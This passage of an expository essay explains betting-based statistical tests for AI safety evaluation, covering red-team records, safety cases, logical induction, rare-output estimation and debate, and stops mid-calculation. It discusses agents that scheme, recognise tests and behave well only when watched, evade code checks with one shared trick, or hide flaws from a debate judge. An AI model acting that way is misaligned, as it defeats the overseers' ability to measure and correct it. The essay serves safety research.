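Statisticians call a betting score of this kind an e-value. They call a test anytime-valid if it remains sound however often someone looks at the results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice since 2016, describes the theory behind e-values and anytime-valid tests as the period's most technically novel development.

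AI testers often choose their next case after seeing how the last one went, and stop after 10 to 50 cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler et al., 2026) treats this kind of testing as a series of bets against the claim that the system reaches a minimum score on every sufficiently large group of inputs. Before each test, the auditor picks a group that looks weak, draws a case from it at random and bets that the system does worse there than claimed. Suppose the claimed minimum is 90% correct and the auditor bets on 70%. Each wrong answer triples the auditor's capital and each right one multiplies it by 7/9, so six wrong answers in 20 multiply it by about 22. The paper's experiments also sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. A sample this small can be enough when a system fails often within some group, but it would provide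 almost no evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues add a second bet, against the auditor's claim to have a strategy that will eventually find a weak group. Winning this bet discredits only that strategy. They prove that a passed audit shows the system is robust everywhere if the auditor, given enough time, would be sure to find any weak group that existed. They warn against such general conclusions when the auditor is weak.

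A team that wants to certify its own agent has to bet against the claim that the agent is unreliable, so that each success earns money. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) applies this to systems built from several agents. The method is meant for teams that watch a reliability dashboard and ship when the number looks good enough, which would invalidate a test with a fixed sample size. Once the capital crosses the threshold, the certificate is permanent. In a check of the software, a certified process kept its certificate through 340 consecutive failures. This is mathematically valid because Ville's inequality covers the first crossing of the threshold, but a customer would want a second test to detect later decline.

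Other betting methods do test for decline. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), the bet is that a deployed system's expected risk has risen above a set level. In *WATCH* (2025), the bet is that new data no longer resemble the old, and the method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) classifies e-values as valid for continuous monitoring and ordinary p-values as invalid. An operator can also average the e-values from several monitors, and the result is a valid e-value even if the monitors depend on one another.

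All these bets depend on a judge to decide which tasks failed, and when failures are rare, the judge's mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose a language model acting as judge catches every failure but also flags 1 good result in 200. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks then gets about six flags per 1,000, five of them false. The Sceptic who bet on a failure rate of 1 in 100 would typically multiply their money by 100 within about 1,000 tasks, even though the developer's claim was true. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes having people label a small sample to estimate the judge's error rates, then adjusting the pass mark for a much larger sample labelled only by the judge. This gives a more powerful test than the human labels alone, provided the judge is accurate enough.

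### What a clean record is worth

Developers often report that a test produced no harmful output at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change anyone's mind. The calculation compares two harm rates, one of them half the other, after a test with 520 prompts, the size of a public benchmark called AdvBench. In betting terms, the developer claims the lower rate and the Sceptic bets on the higher one:

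| Developer claims | Sceptic bets on | Score after no harmful outputs | Score after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

A clean record is strong evidence against common harms, because a Sceptic who bet on a harm rate of 1 in 100 has lost 93% of the money. With a bet on a rate near 1 in 100,000, the Sceptic loses only 0.25% on the same record. Kaur emphasises that at the 1 in 100 rate, a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. A single harmful output also counts against that rate, because someone who bet on it expected about five and loses money on seeing only one.

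If *p* is the Sceptic's rate and *r* is the developer's rate divided by it, the number of clean prompts needed to cut the Sceptic's capital to a fraction τ is approximately

$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{p\,(1-r)}$$

Cutting the Sceptic's capital to a tenth takes 458 prompts when the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, but about 46,000 when they are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as an illustrative limit on how many a tester can run. At that limit, a clean record can't halve the Sceptic's capital if the Sceptic's rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur checked eight sets of tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

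A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. If an attack would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time, one failed attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would if the dangerous model failed on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the safe one on 1 in 2,000. Kaur chose the attack success rates for illustration. If an attack works equally well on both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence about which kind is being tested, however high its success rate.

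### One in 10,000 over three months

The trial safety case by Barrett and colleagues concerns RobotCorp, the invented robotics company with the AI coding agent. Treated as a failure rate, its claim of less than 1 in 10,000 gives the Sceptic one round every three months. To support it with 95% confidence from experience alone, RobotCorp would need a harm-free run so long that a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce it at most 5% of the time:

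$$(1-0.0001)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{-\ln 0.9999}\approx 30{,}000$$

One company would take about 7,500 years to complete that many periods.

Suppose RobotCorp will both buy and sell bets on harm at a price of 1 in 10,000. A bettor who thinks this probability is too high stakes all their capital on no harm. After a harm-free period, that capital grows by a factof 1/0.9999, or about 0.01%. No bettor can gain more, even one who knows for certain that the agent is harmless. Doubling the money this way takes about 6,900 harm-free periods.

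A bettor who thinks RobotCorp's estimate of the risk is too low buys harm tickets and loses the stake in every period without harm. The tickets pay only when the harm occurs, so RobotCorp learns that its estimate was too low from the accident that the safety case was supposed to make almost impossible.

Barrett and colleagues got the number by dividing up a limit of 1 in 10,000, not by estimating it from data. They gave half to harm from human malice and half to everything else, then split the second half equally between the agent's mistakes and its scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues aims the company does not share. Scheming therefore has a limit of 1 in 40,000. The draft assigns all of this to harm that reaches people through product code, although the limit is also supposed to cover harm the agent does directly to the company's own systems. Barrett and colleagues list the lack of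 any derivation for the 1 in 10,000 target among their open objections. They present the case as support for a decision to fund more work, not as proof that the agent is ready, and most of its evidence is still "to be gathered".

A betting test would suit some parts of the case much better than the top claim. The company can plant sabotaged code changes and count how many its checks miss. Suppose a first check misses 1 in 200, and a second misses 1 in 200 of those that get past the first, so that together they miss 1 in 40,000. Testers need about 600 planted changes without a miss to support each 1 in 200 figure with 95% confidence, but about 120,000 to support the combined figure directly.

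The shortcut assumes that a change that gets past the first check is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If the same trick defeats both checks, as many as 1 attempt in 200 could get through, and testing the checks separately would not reveal this. Barrett and colleagues rely on the four elements of their code oversight having no shared way of failing, and they mark this assumption as an unresolved doubt of high severity.

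### What breaks the repetition

The 30,000 periods could run at the same time, with 30,000 companies each using the same agent for three months. But a flaw in the shared model could affect all of them together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns about an extreme version of this problem, in which a system either succeeds at every task, with probability 0.9, or fails at every task. Each task, considered alone, has a 90% chance of success, yet someone betting against the claim that the success rate is at most 90% would make a large profit nine times out of ten. The guarantee fails here because it requires the probability of success to stay within the claimed limit *given the earlier results*, and that probability rises to 100% after the first success.

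Deployment also differs from testing. Kaur requires that test inputs represent what users will ask, and that a pass reflect a general property of the model rather than familiarity with the test. A model that looks safe in a small trial can still reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the queries most likely to trigger a bad response, and reports successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. This helps only while users' queries resemble the tested ones.

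Models change as well, often within the three months that the RobotCorp claim covers. Barrett and colleagues tie their code-oversight claim to a particular model version, its surrounding software and its permissions. After any change, the agent may propose code but not merge it until the company has repeated its checks. This is sensible, but the clean record came from a slightly different system. The betting test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) could help decide whether that record still counts. It gives the old and new models the same prompts, scores their answers and trains a neural network to bet that the two sets of scores differ. If the capital from these bets passes a threshold, the new model's behaviour has changed more than the tester is willing to accept. The test could easily miss a change in something the model does once in 10,000 tasks.

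The hardest case is a system that behaves differently when it is being tested. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent is dangerous, recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. It would pass just as a safe agent would, so even a million clean results can't lower the 5%. Kaur argues more generally that if a single strategic choice governs a model's conduct in every test, further tests reveal nothing beyond that choice. A Sceptic betting on the test results would lose money against such an agent, however dangerous it was.

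Barrett and colleagues consider the agent's possible recognition of tests a serious reason to doubt any argument that it lacks the ability to scheme. Their code checks partly avoid this problem because they inspect what the agent writes in its actual work. But planted faults measure how well the checks catch sabotage designed by humans, and an agent might invent something quite different.

Engineers in other industries rarely rely only on tests that find no failures. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 aircraft-years. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan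 (2026) say that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions their engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one step. They say that safety cases for advanced AI rely too heavily on the developer having found no problems at deployment. They think a better case would also include evidence from training and design, and would continue until the system is retired.

### Numbers from arguments and experts

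When experience can't supply a number, safety engineers can try to build one from their confidence in each part of an argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries this on a small piece of a case about cyberattacks, which claims that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take the model offline within seven days. The piece has seven components. If all must hold and they are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires a confidence *c* in each, where

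$$c^7=0.95\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c\approx 0.993$$

According to the study, such confidence is likely to be extremely difficult to reach, partly because one component is a forecast that executives would shut down a profitable system. A complete safety case has many more components. Even 95% confidence would not support a claim of 1 in 10,000, because the remaining doubt could make up most of the fair price of a harm ticket, as it did for the engineer who was 90% sure.

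The calculation also penalises thoroughness, because each additional uncertain component lowers the total. The study acknowledges this and adds that its components are not really independent, since several may share a team and a budget. It concludes that producing the numbers is difficult but that trying to do so can improve the safety case.

To get probabilities for individual doubts, the study used 50 simulated experts instead of human ones, all run on GPT-4o-mini, a small and long-outdated OpenAI model. Following the Delphi method, they gave estimates in up to five rounds and saw a summary of the previous answers between rounds. On 100 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. The study treats this as preliminary support for the approach and recommends combining language models with people. It also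 found signs that the panel was wrong more often when its members disagreed.

The panel's estimates for the safety case look less convincing. It considered eight doubts, including whether serious attacks might stay undisclosed and whether evaluators under pressure might bias their tests. Its estimates for seven of them were between 62% and 73%. Its estimate for the eighth, that a model might scheme to resist training meant to bring out its abilities, was 19%. The seven doubts are different enough that such similar estimates suggest the panel could barely distinguish them. Repeating the procedure ten times changed each estimate by only a few points, which the study counts as an advantage, but ten runs of the same model can repeat the same mistake.

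Murray and colleagues try to estimate harm directly instead of confidence in an argument. For a particular kind of cyberattack, they estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. They first do this without AI, then ask experts how much a model with a given benchmark score would change each figure. A computer draws random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and combines them into a distribution of yearly losses. This produces statements such as "there is an X% chance of more than Y dollars in damage a year". Murray and colleagues are more optimistic than the confidence study about reaching high confidence in such statements, but they concede that there is little data on harm from AI to check them against.

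Experts are scarce too. For the companion work, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Because the risk models needed thousands of estimates, the researchers also used five simulated experts run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One human specialist then reviewed the simulated experts' estimates of how much AI would help attackers, looking for implausible values. Such a review can't show that the plausible values are right. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that estimates from language models lack empirical validation. They still wanted to investigate such estimates because human experts are few and expensive, and hardly any know both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur.

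Betting could provide some of the missing validation. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, reviewers can see that something is wrong. A Sceptic could test the experts and the language models sooner by betting on some of the model's inputs, such as how often attackers try and how often a particular step succeeds. These inputs concern events that happen many times a year, so where incident records are good enough, the bets could be settled before the yearly total is known.

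## Probabilities that are computed rather than observed

A trained model's weights determine how it will respond to every possible prompt, apart from any randomness added when it picks its words. So whether some prompt of under 1,000 words would lead it to sabotage its own monitoring is a mathematical question with a definite answer. Nobody knows the answer, because there are far too many prompts to try. A betting game can still give meaning to the probability that such a prompt exists, provided the rules limit how much the bettors can compute.

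### Uncertainty about settled facts

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons you might be uncertain about a computer's output before seeing it. You might know its program but not its input, in which case you have to look to find out. Or you might know that it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even but not have done the calculation yourself, in which case you can find the answer by doing it.

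Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about anything that reasoning alone could settle. Suppose the digit is a 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and a coherent Forecaster never prices a statement below another statement that implies it. A Forecaster who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain about the digit. Anyone who quotes 0.1 for a 7 is exposed to a sure loss, because someone with a computer can work out the digit and bet on the winning side.

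The remedy is similar to the one for the covered coin. The testing reading had to specify what the Sceptic had seen, and here it must also specify how much the Sceptic can calculate before the betting closes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 essay by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), similarly defines subjective probability as the best guess of "a smart but still computationally bounded gambler". Such a gambler might give 52% to a party winning the next election and 50% to the trillionth digit of π being even.

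### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction turns this idea into a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market that opens every day, with three parts:

- A deductive process publishes theorems. On day *n* it might publish every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.
- The market lists a price for a share in every sentence of a formal language. A share is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
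- Traders buy and sell. Each trader is a computer program that produces a rule on day *n* for how many shares to trade at any given prices. The program must be efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and the rule must be continuous.

Many shares stay unsettled for a long time, so a trader's wealth on a given day is not a single number. Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's holdings in every "world", meaning every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far. Write *T*ᵢ for the trades of day *i*, including the money paid or received, and consider

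$$\mathbb{W}\,(T_1+T_2+\dots+T_n)$$

for every day *n* and every world $\mathbb{W}$ still possible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. A market that no efficient trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the sentence is proved, the trader could lose everything spent so far. After that, the trader can no longer lose money and gains 50 cents a day indefinitely. A trader can also profit from sentences that never pay out. If arithmetic proves that at least one of two sentences is true, but proves neither individually, a trader can buy ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents. The shares cost 5 dollars in total and are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world.

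Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce unexploitable prices. Their method resembles the defensive forecasting described earlier. Each day the program adds more of the possible traders to one large trading firm, gives each a limited budget, and searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Continuity again guarantees that such prices exist, even for a sentence that says its own price is below 50 cents.

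The resulting prices have many of the properties one would want from a careful reasoner. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same theory, explains that if the prices keep missing a pattern that an efficient program can detect, some trader will get rich by exploiting it. For example, suppose no efficient program can predict the truth of the sentences "this digit of π is a 7" for ever more distant digits. If the price stayed at 0.05, a trader could buy every time and gain an average of 5 cents per share. If it stayed at 0.15, a trader could profit by selling. The price therefore has to approach 0.10, and it does so before anyone has computed the digits.

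The same applies to the behaviour of programs. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The market learns to price the statement "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" near 1 by day *n*, possibly long before anyone could finish running the program on that input. A neural network is also a program, so the market has a price for every exact statement about its outputs.

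### What the market leaves open

None of this helps a developer judge how far to trust a price on the day a model is due for release, because the theorem covers only the long run. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with random numbers, it would still be a logical inductor, because traders can win only a limited amount in a limited number of days.

We also can't calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to 1. Suppose a program could give, for every sentence and every margin, a date after which the price had to be within that margin of 1 if the sentence was a theorem. Mathematicians could then decide whether any given sentence has a proof by searching for one while checking the price after each date. The search would eventually find a proof if one existed. Otherwise the price would settle below 1 and still be outside some margin after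 the date for that margin. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide this for every sentence of a theory able to describe computations, so no program can supply the dates.

Good prices can have a terrible record for a while. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster has its own very distant digit of π, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false otherwise. The right price for each sentence is 0.50. But after the fourth cluster, 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences depend on a single digit, so at least 90% of the list has come out the same way. Someone checking calibration would conclude that the prices were badly wrong. The same could happen with thousands of statements about one AI model if they all depend on a single fact about its training.

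The market also pays out only on sentences that a formal theory can express and prove. A share in a conjecture about prime numbers pays out once the deductive process proves it. "This model has no hidden goals" is not yet a sentence of arithmetic, so somebody would have to define a hidden goal in terms of the weights before the market could price it. Sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute raise a separate difficulty, because bets on them never settle.

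Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use because they run extremely slowly. They compare their algorithm to an idealised theory of prediction that nobody can run but that has inspired useful methods.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC wants something more practical, which it calls a heuristic estimator. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), the estimator takes a mathematical expression *Y*, such as the rate at which a particular network fails, and a set Π of arguments about *Y*, which need not be proofs. Its output $\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)$ is a best guess at the value of *Y* given those arguments.

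An estimator should not be able to predict which way its own estimate will move. If Π′ is a smaller set of arguments contained in Π, this requirement, called iterated estimation, is

$$\mathbb{G}\bigl(\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)\,\big|\,\Pi'\bigr)=\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi')$$

Suppose the current estimate of a failure rate is 0.001, and the estimator has yet to consider a further argument. The argument has a 10% chance of exposing a flaw, which would raise the estimate to 0.0091, and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.0001. The weighted average of these two estimates is 0.001, so the requirement holds. If the average were 0.003, a trader could buy at 0.001 today and expect to sell at three times the price once the estimator had considered the argument.

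The paper's stronger requirement, error orthogonality, rules out errors that the estimator could have predicted from its other estimates. For any other expression *X*, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

$$\mathbb{G}\bigl((Y-\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi))\cdot\mathbb{G}(X\mid\Pi_1)\,\big|\,\Pi_2\bigr)=0$$

If the estimator's own arguments imply that it tends to underestimate failure rates for networks it estimates to be good at recognising tests, it should already have raised its estimates for those networks.

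These requirements enforce consistency, much like de Finetti's coherence, but don't guarantee accuracy. An estimator that answers 0 to every question satisfies both requirements, so estimators also have to be tested against the truth.

### Rare outputs in small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran such a test. They give an estimator a model *M*, an exactly specified distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs, and a formal property *C* that an output either has or lacks. The estimator's task is to estimate

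$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,C(M(x))=1\,]$$

when this is too small to measure by sampling. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why such small numbers matter for safety. An AI system trying to subvert human supervision might misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervisors would fail to notice, and a benchmark of ordinary size would probably contain none of them.

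Wu and Hilton used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, including random Spanish words and strings of computer code. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs. For each model and input distribution, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, so simple sampling would almost always have produced no examples of the rare event.

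Importance sampling searches for inputs that make a rare output more likely, then corrects for sampling those inputs more often than they normally occur. Suppose the output appears exactly when the input contains a word that turns up once in a million inputs. If a sampler puts this word into half its inputs, half of them will produce the output. Each of these counts as only 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths, of a case. The average over all the sampled inputs is then one millionth, the correct probability.

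The alternative, activation extrapolation, works without an example of the rare output. The best version splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair each of the 65,536 observed values of one part with each observed value of the other. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the method counts how many would produce the target token.

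Importance sampling did best in these tests, and extrapolation also beat simple sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling can fail completely when the triggering inputs are hard to find. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, but anyone who treats the output as random can estimate that code's probability at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A model that misbehaves when given a secret password could present the same problem.

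To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton needed a score that works for tiny probabilities. If the true probability is *p* and the estimate is *q*, their loss is

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

For a true probability of 1 in a million, it compares with squared error as follows:

| Estimate | Wu and Hilton's loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 6.70 | 0.00000000000081 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 |
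| 1 in 100,000 | 1.40 | 0.000000000081 |

Squared error penalises the overestimate 100 times more than the underestimate, although both are wrong by a factor of ten. Wu and Hilton's loss penalises the underestimate more, which suits safety work better. An estimator who is unsure of *p* minimises the expected loss by reporting its average value. For the engineer who was 90% sure of the safety argument, that average is 0.00109, the fair price of the harm ticket.

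The loss is undefined for an estimate of exactly 0, which several methods often produced. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. They checked that the formula worked on tokens left out of the fit, but a developer facing an unmeasurable probability would have no true values to fit it to. The tests also covered only single tokens and inputs whose tokens were independent of one another, whereas an agent's dangerous behaviour would probably involve long chains of actions.

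A July 2026 successor, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, introduces a family of proper scoring rules for these estimates and a method that approaches the rare event in stages. If one in ten inputs reaches the first stage, and one in ten of the inputs at each stage reaches the next, then one in a billion reaches the ninth. Each stage needs only enough inputs to measure a probability of about 0.1.

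### ARC's larger plan

The ARC essay describes how estimates like these could eventually make a powerful model safe. Researchers would watch a model during training, record each new piece of structure as it formed, and give it to an estimator as advice. The estimator would then calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, even if nobody had ever seen a catastrophic output, and the developer would train the model until that probability was acceptably low.

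ARC wants the estimator to be "mechanistic", a word it admits it cannot yet define clearly. Roughly, the estimator must never assume that behaviour it has not examined resembles behaviour it has examined. The essay illustrates this with the task of estimating an average score over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 530 scores of +1 and 470 of −1. A sampler divides the surplus of 60 by 1,000 and gets 0.06. A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that the scores behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, so the 1,000 known scores give no information about the rest. It divides 60 by 2³⁰ and gets 0.00000006. If the presumption is right, the true average is typically around 0.00003 from zero, and the sampler's estimate is far too large.

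If the presumption is wrong, the mechanistic answer could be very inaccurate. ARC hopes that whenever the presumption fails, some structure explains the failure, and researchers could then give that structure to the estimator. They would have to find it during training, because cryptographic methods may be able to scramble a finished program so thoroughly that nobody can recover its structure.

ARC has made progress on the estimator. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of one simple type of neural network with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. The rest of the plan is much less developed. The essay concedes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice, and describes continued failure to find good examples as "a huge red flag". It also says that ARC has spent little time on realistic inputs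 or on defining which outcomes should count as good.

### What would settle a bet on an estimate

The simplest ticket on an estimated failure rate pays 1 dollar if the model fails on one input drawn at random. Its fair price in dollars equals the estimated rate. But if that rate is 1 in a billion, bettors would need billions of tickets to learn whether the estimate is accurate, as with the failure rates discussed earlier.

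Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs could settle a bet on the rate itself. But a token with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times, give or take two, so the "true" value at the low end of their range is uncertain by nearly half. This many runs is practical for a four-layer model and a single token, but would take about 490,000 years of running time for an agent whose tasks each take an hour.

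Somebody might instead find an input that triggers the failure, which would settle a bet that such an input exists. A failed search would not prove that there is no such input, as the SHA-256 example shows. A mathematical proof that the failure rate lies below some limit would settle the bet permanently. ARC turned to heuristic arguments because it does not expect to have proofs for large networks.

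The remaining evidence for trusting the estimator is its record on questions whose answers people can check. A Sceptic could bet against its estimates for thousands of measurable outputs and fail to make money. Trusting it on unmeasurable outputs would still require assuming that its errors there are similar. Training undermines this assumption, because a developer who adjusts a model until the estimated risk is low may lower the real risk or may find a model for which the estimate is wrong. ARC recognises this danger and says the estimator must be robust to a model that works against it, but a good record on models that nobody trained to lower the estimate cannot establish this robustness.

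### Debate as a betting game

Some safety claims rest on a long argument rather than on a network's output. In AI debate, two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge who can check one small step of the argument but not all of it. In the original recursive version, one debater splits the claim into parts, the other picks a part to challenge, and they repeat this until the part is simple enough to judge.

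A dishonest debater can defeat this method by hiding the flaw. Suppose the claim is that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but the opponent would have to factorise the number to find out which. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

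In a paper whose latest version dates from July 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier job. The opponent, called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only has to set prices. The other debater, the prover, bets against them. In the terms used here, the estimator is the Forecaster and the prover is the Sceptic. The game goes as follows:

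1. The prover states whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives it a probability. The prover receives a small reward that is larger on average the closer this probability is to the prover's answer.
2. The prover declares the estimator's probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. The estimator prices the parts jointly, giving a probability to every combination of true and false. A random draw from these probabilities then settles the prover's bet on the claim above.
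4. The prover chooses one part, and the game repeats with that part as the new claim.
5. At the bottom, a human judgement settles the last bet.

A bet in an intermediate round pays the prover

$$\pm\,r^k\,(z-\hat p)$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimator's price for the claim, *z* is 1 if the drawn answers to the parts make the claim true and 0 if they do not, and the sign depends on whether the prover called the price too low or too high. This is the ticket bet *s*(*x* − *p*) again, with a stake of *r*ᵏ. The number *k* counts down to zero and *r* is less than 1, so the stakes rise towards the final round. The unusual feature is the settlement. Until the last round, the estimator's prices for the parts settle the bets on its earlier price for the whole, so an estimator that contradicts itself loses money even if nobody yet knows the truth.

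Consider a true claim that a piece of code is safe, made up of three parts that must all hold. The stake is 1/3 on the main claim and 1 on the part that the human judges, and the opening reward is at most 1/9. Suppose the estimator prices the main claim at only 0.30. The prover collects 0.30 × 1/9, or about 0.03, on average from the opening reward, and declares the price too low. To be consistent, the estimator's prices must leave a 70% chance that at least one part fails, so at least one part must have a price of 0.77 or less. The prover picks that part, the human finds it true, and the prover gains at least another 0.23. The estimator loses about 0.27 in total. If it had priced the main claim and every part at 1, it would have lost only the opening reward of 0.11.

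Now suppose the claim is false because one of its three parts is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can assign probability 0 to the main claim and 2/3 to each part. The prover then gets no opening reward, and its expected gain from picking a part at random is zero, so the estimator defeats the dishonest argument without finding the flaw.

### Stability

The honest prover's success depends on a condition called stability. The argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer to a part is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε, for any dependence between the errors, and at every step the debate might reach. The protocol sets *r* to 1/ρ.

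Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose two thirds of them do. Errors would have to affect a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, to overturn the majority. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the majority is certain to be overturned. The claim is therefore 4-stable, however many studies there are.

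Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. The estimator can price the claim at 0 and each step at 0.999, as if exactly one unknown step were false. With the stakes from the code example, an honest prover earns only 0.001 from this estimator, compared with 0.11 from one that states the true prices. The estimator therefore does better by giving the wrong answer. Its prices would be exactly right for a dishonest argument with one hidden flaw. The protocol cannot distinguish that argument from the honest one, so it rejects both, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. They suggest using computer-checked proofs for delicate mathematical steps and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

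For an argument with *d* levels of splitting, they prove that an honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every question that arises, has an expected reward of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

For every prover, some estimator limits the average reward to this amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error η. This limit holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable. Earlier versions defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. The current version corrects this.

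Unlike logical induction's guarantee, this one covers finite debates, but it can require many debates and a lot of computation. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, so a developer would need thousands of debates to get a useful training signal. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts per level, which is already about a billion for ten parts. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs the estimator using the true answers at every step, so nobody can carry out the construction, and ordinary training would have to find the estimator another way.

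A developer could use such a debate as part of a safety case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a 2025 sketch by Buhl and others that combines theoretical results about debate with experiments, and say it has "a lot more holes to fill". One hole is that human judges may make systematic errors. In betting terms, the last ticket then pays out on what people believe, and every price above it in the chain will reflect their errors. The theorem also limits the prover's reward only on average across many questions, so we can learn little from a low average about whether the answer to a particular safety question is right.

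### Whether the next model is scheming

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a question of this sort. They imagine a company that uses its current AI agents to research the safety of the next generation. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

$$P(\text{the next agent is not scheming}\mid\text{evidence})$$

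If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such estimates could be badly overconfident even if none of the research agents is trying to deceive anyone.

Part of the danger lies in combining the evidence. Suppose the company starts out giving a 50% chance that the next agent is scheming, and its current agents write ten papers about it. Each paper would certainly report good news if the new agent were not scheming, and would do so half the time if it were. All ten report good news. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to

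$$\frac{(1/2)^{10}}{1+(1/2)^{10}}\approx 0.1\%$$

But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, in which case they would report good news about a scheming agent too. A scheming agent would then produce ten good results with a probability of 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.101, and the probability of scheming is

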